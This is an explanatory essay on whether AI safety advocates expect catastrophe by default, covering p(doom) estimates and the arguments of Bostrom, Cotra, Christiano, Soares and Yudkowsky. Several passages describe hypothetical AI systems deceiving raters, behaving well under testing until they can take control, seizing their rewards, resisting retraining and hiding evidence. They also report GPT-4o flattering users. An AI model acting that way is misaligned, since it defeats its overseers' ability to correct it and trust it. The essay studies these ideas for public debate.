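# Whether AI safety advocates expect catastrophe by default or a small chance of severe harm

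## The claims that get confused

AI safety advocates are researchers, campaigners and policy workers who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that this deserves action now. Critics often accuse them of assuming that every new AI system will be a disaster, which would make each release without a catastrophe another failed prediction. Jones (2026) made a version of this charge in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a campaign concerned with AI's everyday harms. People in the industry, Jones wrote, have been announcing unimaginable risks for years, and "None of that has come to pass."

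Most AI safety advocates put the probability of catastrophe below one half, so they do not expect it by default. Few say that current AI systems will cause disaster. A minority says that superintelligence will, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, which no company has yet built. Soares and Yudkowsky make the gravest prediction in the debate in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they answer "No" and explain that their worry is about "forthcoming advances in AI".

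Public debate in September 2026 mixed claims about present and future AI systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to Nairobi Law Monthly, but worried that the technology might soon begin to improve itself. Anyone who saw only the 10 percent figure could easily think it referred to the risk from today's chatbots.

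### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, in which people might survive but no longer decide anything important. One example is an AI takeover, in which AI systems, instead of people, hold lasting control of the world. A takeover might or might not kill everyone, and extinction could also happen without one, for instance if a group of people used AI to design a biological weapon.

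Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental work, though surveys define it differently. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The boundary between the two is unclear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a system that works alone on a task for days or weeks, as a smart employee would, but with more skill than the most capable humans. This goes past AGI as most people define it, but whether it counts as superintelligence depends on how far the system surpasses those humans.

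Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. "Misaligned" is narrower than "harmful", and *Risk Areas*, an online guide to AGI safety, separates misalignment from misuse and mistakes. In misuse, a person instructs the system to do harm. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. In misalignment, it takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose because it has confused two medicines has made a mistake, and people can worry about such mistakes without holding any theory of AI takeover.

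P(doom) is a half-joking, half-technical term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency to measure. Other records, such as those of species that died out, supply a rough base rate, but it fits the case badly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, has said that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", as quoted in Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The same article reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

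This spread comes partly from disagreement and partly from different definitions of doom. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Someone who gives AI takeover a 30 percent chance and thinks half of all takeovers would end in extinction could honestly give their p(doom) as either 30 percent or 15 percent.

### Who counts as an advocate

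A high estimate of the risk does not by itself make someone an advocate. Lina Khan called herself an optimist about AI while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. According to AISafety.info, when the interviewer asked whether that meant her p(doom) was zero, she said it was more like 15 percent. Many campaigners would regard 15 percent as an emergency. This example suggests that they differ from Khan over how to respond to a risk of that size.

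Advocates also do not share an employer or a single set of beliefs. Some, like Hubinger, work at the companies that build the most advanced models, while others protest outside those companies' offices. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics of their own AI company and complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They settle on Soares and Yudkowsky's book as the nearest thing to a canonical case. That is a fair choice for an essay, since the book states its thesis without hedging, but rebutting it leaves the more moderate positions largely unanswered.

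Advocates are also a different group from AI researchers at large. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey from the summer of 2024. Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry, and 87 percent held that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The 3 percent figure doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, because they were only naming their biggest worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance could still answer "malicious use", the most common answer. But the figure does rule out the idea that AI researchers as a group are preoccupied with existential risk.

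Even the research field called "AI safety" covers more than the advocates' concern. A review of 383 peer-reviewed safety papers from before November 2023, which one of the reviewers summarised in Tech Policy Press, found a very diverse set of risks. For example, an engineer who studies why an image classifier fails in fog is doing safety research, but may have no opinion on superintelligence.

Critics of present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the copying of artists' work, form another group. They can be as hostile to the AI companies as any safety advocate, but many of them distrust talk of extinction and often suspect that it serves the industry. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) recalls that the technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products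 and plays down more ordinary damage. At a talk for Marx's latest book, wennerberg asked why the people who fear extinction and the people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. A person can consistently worry about both, and some do, but the two groups disagree about where attention should go.

### Three views in outline

Much of what advocates say about catastrophe falls under one of three headings.

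Soares and Yudkowsky hold the near-certainty view, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost surely kill everyone. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page *March to Stop Superintelligence*, which calls for a protest in Washington, says that if any group anywhere builds such a system using "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The organisers add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

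The minority-chance view is that the chance of catastrophe is roughly 1 to 40 percent, which is high enough to require action. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent falls within that range.

The rare-failure view is that most AI systems or uses are beneficial, but a small fraction could do severe harm that is hard to detect beforehand. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a single company's models. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025 would, on their own, take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

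One person can hold both the minority-chance and rare-failure views. Hubinger, an internal reviewer of that report, again called the risk from existing models low in 2026, and put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 percent, without giving an upper limit. These statements are compatible because the first is about existing models and the second about more powerful future ones.

### Three questions that separate them

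Two advocates who are answering different questions may wrongly appear to disagree, or to agree. It helps to check which systems an alarming statement covers, what conditions it assumes, and which outcomes it counts.

| View | Which systems? | Under what conditions? | What does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty | A future superintelligence | Developers use something like present methods and understanding | The death of everyone on Earth |
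| Minority-chance | Advanced AI of the coming years and decades | Usually the effort that the speaker expects people to make | Existential catastrophe for the whole world, over a decade or longer |
| Rare-failure | Today's models and their near successors | Developers apply their usual training and safeguards | Severe harm from one system, one use or one action |

The charge that advocates cry wolf depends largely on which system a forecast is about. A harmless chatbot does not disprove a forecast about superintelligence. That forecast could turn out to be wrong if superintelligence arrived and all went well. Until then, critics can reasonably object that it is hard to test, which is a real weakness but not the same as a record of false alarms.

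Conditions are easier to miss, because speakers put them in a subordinate clause and headlines leave them out. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, said in November 2025 that the chance of losing control was "definitely over 90%". Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, quotes the rest of the sentence, in which Tegmark supposes that companies can go on launching superintelligence legally with nothing like the US Food and Drug Administration to stop them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, also stated a condition in remarks that Axios reported that month. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". To turn either statement into a forecast of what will happen, a listener has to know how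 likely the speaker thinks the condition is.

Someone can be nearly certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would cause catastrophe and still have a p(doom) in the middle of the minority-chance range. Suppose a person is 95 percent sure that such a system would kill everyone, but sees only a 30 percent chance that any company will build it, because governments may step in or better methods may arrive. That person's estimate of the chance of extinction by this route is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29 percent. The near-certainty and minority-chance views contradict each other only when both are estimates of how likely disaster is once such a superintelligence exists. Advocates disagree deeply about that likelihood because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

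Well-known estimates differ in both the period they cover and the outcome they describe. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within a decade. Amodei told Axios that there is a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which might mean much less than extinction. In a November 2026 passage that wennerberg reproduces, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would keep the reader from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. These figures are closer to estimates of three different risks, though they look like competing estimates of the same risk when a news story lists them together.

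These claims can also be about a single AI system rather than the whole world. A model that does something dangerous in one task out of a million is a safe and helpful product for nearly everyone who uses it, but over a billion tasks it will do something dangerous about a thousand times. It can therefore be true both that the system almost always behaves well and that it will cause serious harm somewhere.

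### What people mean by "doomer"

The label "doomer" obscures these distinctions because people use it, usually with hostility, for anyone worried about AI catastrophe, however likely they think it is. TechTarget describes it as a name for a particularly extreme subset of people concerned about existential risk, and as more often a pejorative than a self-description.

In arguments about extinction, "doomer" covers at least three attitudes. The mildest is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to take seriously and to make some sacrifices to prevent. Some people call Hinton a doomer on this basis. Soares and Yudkowsky hold roughly the second, stronger view, that extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. The third is fatalism, the belief that doom is inevitable and there is no point in trying to prevent it. Climate campaigners use "doomer" for people who have given up, and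 readers who know the word from there may assume it means the same in the AI debate, where very few people are fatalists. The organisers of the *March to Stop Superintelligence*, for example, want an international treaty to ban the technology, and people who thought a ban could make no difference would have little reason to march for it.

Some writers reserve "doomer" for the most confident pessimists. A forum post called *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers think humanity is almost certainly lost on its present course, and often put their p(doom) above 95 or even 99 percent. Worriers' estimates range from below 0.1 percent to above 90 percent, and they disagree among themselves about nearly everything, including whether to continue AGI research. Dismissers think the risk should play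 no part in policy. The post offers a guess that most people who work on AGI safety or policy are worriers, but that camp is so broad that a reader can infer little about a member's p(doom).

Other uses of "doomer" are looser. Fortune (2026) described the "doomer mindset" as the belief that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity, which would include many people whose main fear is unemployment. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, declared in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios explained in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) that he chiefly meant the fear that one company's model would come to dominate all the others. Sacks pointed to vigorous competition among five American companies, which is evidence against a monopoly but has no direct bearing on whether superintelligence from any of them would be safe.

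## What "by default" means when advocates say it

Advocates who say that AI will bring catastrophe by default mean that a catastrophe will probably happen if people make only some baseline amount of effort to prevent it. They often don't say what that baseline is, and it varies.

Taken literally, "by default" could mean with no safety work at all. Every leading company already does some, so a claim about a world without any has little bearing on the real one. More often, speakers mean that present practice continues, with companies training and testing models much as they do now and governments adding little. Some mean the path they expect, including any better methods and new laws they think are on the way. In that last sense, "catastrophe by default" means that catastrophe is probable, so a speaker can't consistently add that it probably won't happen. Someone who means present practice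 can add that, if they expect practice to improve.

Even the most pessimistic advocates use the phrase conditionally. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work. Their forecast depends on present methods and understanding, and also on politics. They describe human extinction as "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development, but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it.

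### Bostrom's argument of 2014

One of the best-known uses of the phrase is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose eighth chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" His argument there rests on three theses.

- The first-mover thesis: the first superintelligence could gain a lead so large that no rival could stop it from shaping the future.
- The orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be a kind one.
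- The instrumental convergence thesis: systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because things like resources help with nearly everything.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a machine whose only goal is to solve a problem in pure mathematics would still seek the resources that people depend on. They add that people might be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with humans.

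Bostrom's argument for disaster depends on a combination of theses, because an immensely powerful system could use its power well, and one with bizarre goals could be too weak for them to matter. He argues that the first superintelligence might have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike any human's, and would likely have reason to gather resources without limit. People need many of those resources to live, and their bodies are made of useful atoms too, so the system could have both the means and a reason to do things that end in human extinction.

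Bostrom phrased the chapter's title as a question, and he writes mostly about what may or could easily happen. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the book's reasoning, states the central thesis as existential catastrophe being "a plausible default outcome" of a rapid rise to superintelligence, which is itself only "a serious possibility." Quillette (2024), in a retrospective ten years after the book came out, summarised the same step as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom." Few people would call an outcome with a 10 percent chance very likely, though it can still be plausible. Bostrom's text gives the stronger reading some support, because he thinks resource-seeking is likely, but his argument as a whole establishes a serious danger without putting a number on it.

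An obvious objection is that developers would test such a system in a confined setting before letting it act in the world. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly system that was intelligent enough would see that good behaviour was its way out of confinement. It would behave well while it was weak and act on its real goals only once nobody could stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn. This answer is coherent, but it implies that passing the tests is weak evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe systems would both pass. Critics can fairly ask what evidence would ever satisfy someone who accepts the argument.

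Bostrom's baseline is a world in which superintelligence arrives before anyone has learned to control it. Much of the rest of his book is about how to avoid that. In Betz's reconstruction, Bostrom thinks containment is unreliable and puts his hope in designing a superintelligence's goals.

### Cotra and Karnofsky spell out the baseline

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was much more explicit about her conditions. Her 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, is about AI powerful enough to set off an explosion in science and technology. Cotra argued that a takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, if scaling up the training methods of the time was enough to produce such models, and if companies made what she called a "naive safety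 effort". She adopted the assumptions about racing and naive effort "not because I believe they are true" but because they gave a clear starting point for discussing what might help.

In Cotra's scenario, companies making a naive effort still work hard to make models behave in everyday situations, so that the models don't insult users or delete a customer's code. But the companies take no special precautions against a takeover.

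Cotra explains why this might not be enough through an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. People rate Alex's work, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. But the raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores better by telling them what they want to hear than by being accurate. If Alex understands its own training well enough, its highest-scoring strategy is to always look safe and to deceive people when that raises its score. This does limited damage while people remain firmly in charge. Later, when many copies of Alex are doing research too fast for anyone to follow, the same strategy favours taking control of the rewards. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may learn only to wait for a better opportunity.

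Cotra described her conclusion as "a narrow, but strong, claim" and said she was not confident even in that. She argued that avoiding takeover would probably take measures beyond the ordinary ones, but said she was not claiming that it is inherently extremely difficult.

Holden Karnofsky, her manager at the time, retold the argument for general readers in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He called disaster likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)" and explained in a note that "likely" meant more than 50/50. He compared his approach to asking where a ship is pointed now, instead of where it will end up. The comparison is helpful because a ship pointed at rocks usually misses them if someone is steering.

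By 2023 Karnofsky was writing that "danger is likely by default - but not assured". He thought the outcome depended on things nobody could yet predict, such as how accurately people would reward good behaviour, and whether a model would more naturally learn to do what its supervisor hoped for or to make its supervisor think it had. He gave at least a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover even if the groups working to prevent one stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He also used "default" to mean the presumption an argument should start from. He thought that because a takeover is a fairly specific event, people should presume that luck might be enough to avoid one until someone shows otherwise.

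### Christiano's statement of September 2026

In September 2026, Axios reported Paul Christiano's remark about building superintelligence "without more robust alignment". The remark comes from a short post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), which begins with the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. Christiano thought this could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then do more and better research, producing still better systems. If that loop were strong enough, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade.

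His other concern was that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide evidence of what they did. Christiano wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggested this was more than a theoretical possibility. He laid out both concerns before adding the warning about losing control that Axios quoted.

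In a footnote to the same post, Christiano estimated the "all-things-considered" risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He added that these figures were his subjective beliefs and didn't come from a precise model. He can consistently expect disaster and still consider it unlikely within three years, because superintelligence may take longer to arrive, developers may slow down, or alignment may improve in time.

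Two months later Christiano was more worried, and he again gave both kinds of figure. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down much. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he cited hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems to explain why his view had changed. At a lecture in Toronto the week before the interview, he had put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could. That estimate covered three years, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

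Developers couldn't get the better alignment Christiano has in mind just by choosing it. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Turning a default into a forecast

The relation between the two kinds of claim is simple arithmetic:

Total risk = P(too little effort) × risk without enough effort + P(enough effort) × risk with enough effort

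Suppose an advocate thinks the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if people make no extra effort to prevent it and 5 percent if they make enough. She also thinks there's a 75 percent chance that they will make enough. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24 percent. She can consistently say both "doom by default" and "probably not doom", because the first refers to the 80 percent and the second to the 24 percent.

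Most of her 24 percent comes from the one case in four in which people do too little, so her total depends heavily on how she expects people to behave. If she lowered the chance of enough effort from 75 to 40 percent, the total would rise to 50 percent, even though her opinion of the technology hadn't changed. Two advocates can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is by default and still report very different values of p(doom), because one has more faith in governments and companies.

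An advocate with a fairly low p(doom) might still campaign hard because, with these numbers in the formula, raising the chance of enough effort by ten percentage points lowers the total risk by 7.5 points.

If "enough" effort means whatever amount turns out to work, the risk with enough effort is close to zero by definition, and the formula gives almost no information. The advocate has to name specific measures, such as a set of tests or a limit on the speed of development, and estimate how likely people are to adopt them and how well they would work. Effort also comes in degrees, so dividing it into "enough" and "not enough" is a simplification.

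Combining figures from different dates in the formula can also give a wrong result. If Christiano had held his 15 percent total and his 50 percent risk estimate for the fastest path at the same time, he could have given that path at most a 30 percent chance, since 0.30 × 0.50 is 15 percent. But his one-year estimate rose from 4 to about 10 percent between the two statements, and his three-year total had probably risen too, so the published numbers aren't enough to work out how likely he now thinks the fastest path is.

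A baseline can also go out of date, and Cotra's from 2022 no longer quite describes practice at Anthropic. Her imaginary company is not especially vigilant about takeover, whereas Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is roughly the kind of precaution she left out. Such precautions may or may not be close to sufficient, but anyone who repeats her conclusion today should say which year's practice they mean.

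### "Alignment by default"

More hopeful people use an opposite phrase, "alignment by default", which has a similarly wide range of meanings on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place.

In its strongest sense, "alignment by default" means that intelligence brings good values with it, so a misaligned superintelligence would be close to impossible. There is little evidence for this claim, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Even if it were true, it might not be reassuring, because a machine that had discovered the true morality could conclude that the matter in human bodies should be put to better use.

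A more modest claim is that ordinary commercial effort will be enough to prevent catastrophe. On this view, misaligned superintelligence is possible, but companies have strong reasons not to release a product that acts against its users, and aligned systems could help contain any misaligned ones. A weaker version is that commercial effort alone might not be enough, but employees' usual concerns, existing social norms and ordinary regulation would make up the difference. Some people go further and say that alignment is already happening by default in current models.

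Cotra disagrees with the commercial version on substance. She accepts that ordinary effort would probably make very powerful models "safe and aligned in all easily-visible ways", but she worries that commercial pressure rewards companies for fixing the faults that customers and testers notice, and a model that was waiting for its chance would show none. The dispute is about whether dangerous misalignment would first appear as small failures that companies could see and correct. That seems plausible for a chatbot that lies to customers, but less plausible for a system that has learned which lies people catch.

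The version of "alignment by default" that relies on ordinary regulation may not conflict with "doom by default". Someone might expect worried staff and new laws to bring the risk down to 5 percent, and call this alignment by default because such reactions are normal. Cotra would class some of the same reactions as countermeasures, so the two could give the same probability of catastrophe while using slogans that sound like opposites.

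### Does the conditional form mislead?

A critic could complain that this lets advocates sound more certain than they are, because they can get attention with the alarming conditional and fall back on a modest probability when challenged. Some evidence supports the complaint, at least about the effect. Christiano put "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" in the body of his post and his figures of 4 and 15 percent in a footnote. Axios quoted the sentence without the figures. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, opened by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" against a takeover in the next year or so. Christiano had offered the coin toss as the odds on the most reckless path. Wilkins quoted that condition two paragraphs later, but by then a reader would have taken the odds for a bad case as the best we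 could hope for.

The conditional form also makes the claim hard to refute. If superintelligence arrives and nothing terrible happens, advocates can say people must have made enough effort. Cotra anticipated a related difficulty. Models already misbehaved in small ways that developers could correct, which alarmed people who feared takeover and reassured those who didn't. She thought the two sides might go on citing the same evidence for years.

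Advocates can reply that a warning has to describe what happens if people ignore it. A doctor may tell a patient that an infection is likely to be fatal without antibiotics, while expecting the patient to take them and recover. If the doctor mentioned only the overall chance of death, which might be 2 percent, the patient might not understand why the antibiotics mattered. Cotra gave a similar reason for her assumptions. She had found that conversations about the likelihood of takeover tended to turn to how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to establish first what a response would have to achieve.

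This is a good defence of making conditional claims, but it doesn't excuse leaving out how likely prevention is to work. The doctor also tells her patient that antibiotics usually work. Her estimate of what happens without them is based on records of untreated infections. Nobody has observed a superintelligence built without precautions, so an advocate's estimate of 80 percent is a judgement and deserves less confidence than hers.

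The defence also depends on the condition being a realistic possibility. Cotra and Karnofsky both thought theirs was, because competition could push companies to race ahead with few precautions, whatever the companies intended. A speaker who thinks the condition is unlikely and doesn't say so will frighten people without informing them. Stating the condition can take little space. EconoTimes fit Christiano's time period, probability and condition into one headline.

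## The argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

Soares and Yudkowsky set out the near-certainty view for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and Soares is its president. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody understands in detail how they work.
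2. Training does not settle what a system will end up wanting.
3. Most of the things it might want leave no room for people.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People would get no second try after a failure.

Critics disagree about which step is weakest. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) contends that the argument leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Another reviewer, in *IABIED Book Review*, disputes only the difficulty of alignment and doubts that there are good arguments against the rest.

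### What the claim covers

The thesis is about a machine that would be "smarter than humanity collectively", a phrase Kraus quotes from the book, and not about today's chatbots. The book calls the thesis "an easy call", but it doesn't treat the timing of superintelligence as easy to predict and makes no firm prediction of it. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates the thesis from two other claims: that people may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that they should take dramatic action to stop until they have better ones.

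The condition about present techniques is loose. Harms thinks AI may go through several changes of paradigm before superintelligence, and that training on human ratings could be obsolete by then. It might then be unclear whether the new methods were still "remotely like" today's. Read broadly, the thesis covers almost any superintelligence built in the next few decades, but it might cover none if read strictly. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to intend the broad reading, since they object to building minds that nobody understands, whatever the training method.

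Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to technology in general. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Are you anti-technology?*, they support nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even think London was right to industrialise on coal, although the smoke gave many people lung cancer. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think it risks the entire species. They are hopeful about what a well-aimed superintelligence could do, and in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that they would both think it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created one. In the meantime, they think narrowly focused AI can speed up medical research without the same danger.

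*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists many p(doom) figures but cautions against trusting them. It recommends giving a separate probability for each way that society might respond. A person may have a high p(doom) because she thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because she thinks people can prevent it but won't. If listeners wrongly assume she means the first, they may give up, which could help make the prediction come true. The article also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading the numbers "a bit like baseball cards". It says that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the field immediately.

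Yudkowsky has given a number, though. According to Kraus, he told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. On their page, the authors deny that Yudkowsky's confidence is 99.999 percent, a figure Hinton had attributed to him, and call that "an insane degree of confidence". The two figures are further apart than they look, because the first leaves a 1 in 200 chance of survival and the second leaves 1 in 100,000. But even the lower figure goes beyond the book's thesis, because it also requires near-certainty that someone will build a dangerous AI in Roose's lifetime.

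### Whether training can produce the right goals

Engineers build a language model by arranging billions of numbers in repetitive structures. An automatic procedure then adjusts those numbers for months until the outputs score well, so no one writes the model's behaviour line by line. Soares and Yudkowsky describe the result as "grown, not crafted". They compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Critics mostly accept this description but dispute the conclusions drawn from it.

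*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, not an emotion. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its pieces and lays traps as though it wants to win. The book argues that training any system to succeed at difficult tasks will tend to make it goal-directed in this sense. But several goals can produce the same behaviour during training. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with a game called CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Going to the end had earned just as much reward in training as going to the coin.

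Soares and Yudkowsky expect something similar on a much larger scale and illustrate it with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving offspring, but it gave humans a taste for sweet food and sex instead of a desire to spread their genes. Once people were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An AI's goals might likewise match its training until it became clever enough to have new options. The book's fictional chatbot, Mink, learns to delight its users, but once it is powerful, gibberish that no user ever typed may satisfy its goals better. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in training "can become really big deviations once the AI is smarter".

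Many critics consider evolution a poor model for AI training. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can only act on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every number in the network directly. Kraus adds that no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and make changes. The philosopher Will MacAskill raises similar objections in his review of the book and argues that alignment does not have to be perfect to prevent a catastrophe.

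Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to MacAskill that engineers have tools that evolution lacked, but that these probably won't be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He said the case doesn't rest on the analogy to evolution, which only illustrates how complicated the link can be between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants.

That is a fair defence of the analogy, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the book's. Evolution and CoinRun show that goals can go wrong in this way, not that they nearly always will. Putting the coin in random places during training helps the AI learn to go to the coin. This kind of fix may not always work on a more capable system, because once it has the wrong goal, it has a reason to resist retraining, but developers might catch the problem earlier.

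In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, identified another difference between AI training and evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not simply make them care about it. A language model learns concepts such as goodness and honesty from human writing. Training might then turn those concepts into motives, but it might not, because a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

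The behaviour of existing models is also evidence, though people disagree about how much. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary training will avoid catastrophic misalignment, partly because today's models seem friendly. Harms replies that they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much harm. He points to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users after it was trained on their approval. Like Cotra, he thinks human ratings reward a model for saying what the raters want to hear, so a model rated by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

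Carlsmith complains that some people treat every alignment failure as important evidence but learn nothing from the successes. He's right that this is inconsistent, because if an erratic early chatbot made the near-certainty view more likely, well-behaved later ones must make it at least slightly less likely. The adjustment may be small, since Soares and Yudkowsky's theory is also consistent with weak systems behaving well.

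### Whether strange goals would be fatal

Soares and Yudkowsky believe a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They imagine intelligent birds that care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. This feels as natural to the birds as our horror of murder does to us, but people designing an ideal world would never think to spend resources on it. A superintelligence might care as little about human happiness as we do about the number of stones in a nest, in which case it would use the matter and energy that keep us alive for something else.

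The argument holds that we can be confident an AI's goals would be bad without knowing what they would be. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where nobody knows the winning number but anyone can safely predict that a particular ticket will lose. The comparison only works if training resembles a random draw from all possible goals, and it doesn't, because training favours some results over others. Critics point out that infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points and nearly all of them predict new points badly, yet large neural networks regularly learn patterns that predict well. We can therefore infer little from the number of possible bad goals unless we know which goals training tends to produce, and nobody yet knows that for a superintelligence.

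One objection is that an AI might care about people just enough to leave them alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses are still around, though the economy no longer needs them, because some humans enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would also spare us, but only if it preferred us to whatever it could make from our bodies, and he thinks nobody knows how to give an AI that preference. Soares's reply therefore depends on the earlier claim that training can't reliably produce the right goals.

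Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives but denies that this is enough for doom. He thinks the book updates an older argument that a machine with almost perfect values, lacking only, say, a dislike of boredom, could create a worthless world if it had unlimited power. That is a good reason not to let any AI become dictator of the universe, and he wouldn't trust a human with that power either. But companies are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and an assistant can behave strangely in some situations without trying to seize power.

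Carlsmith gives the example of image-recognition software. A carefully altered image can make it mistake a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, but it works reasonably well on most new pictures. An AI assistant might likewise have odd motives that mattered only in rare or harmless situations. It could refuse an order it considered abhorrent and still let people retrain it or shut it down. For the argument to hold, imperfect training would have to destroy this willingness to accept correction, and Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has shown that it does.

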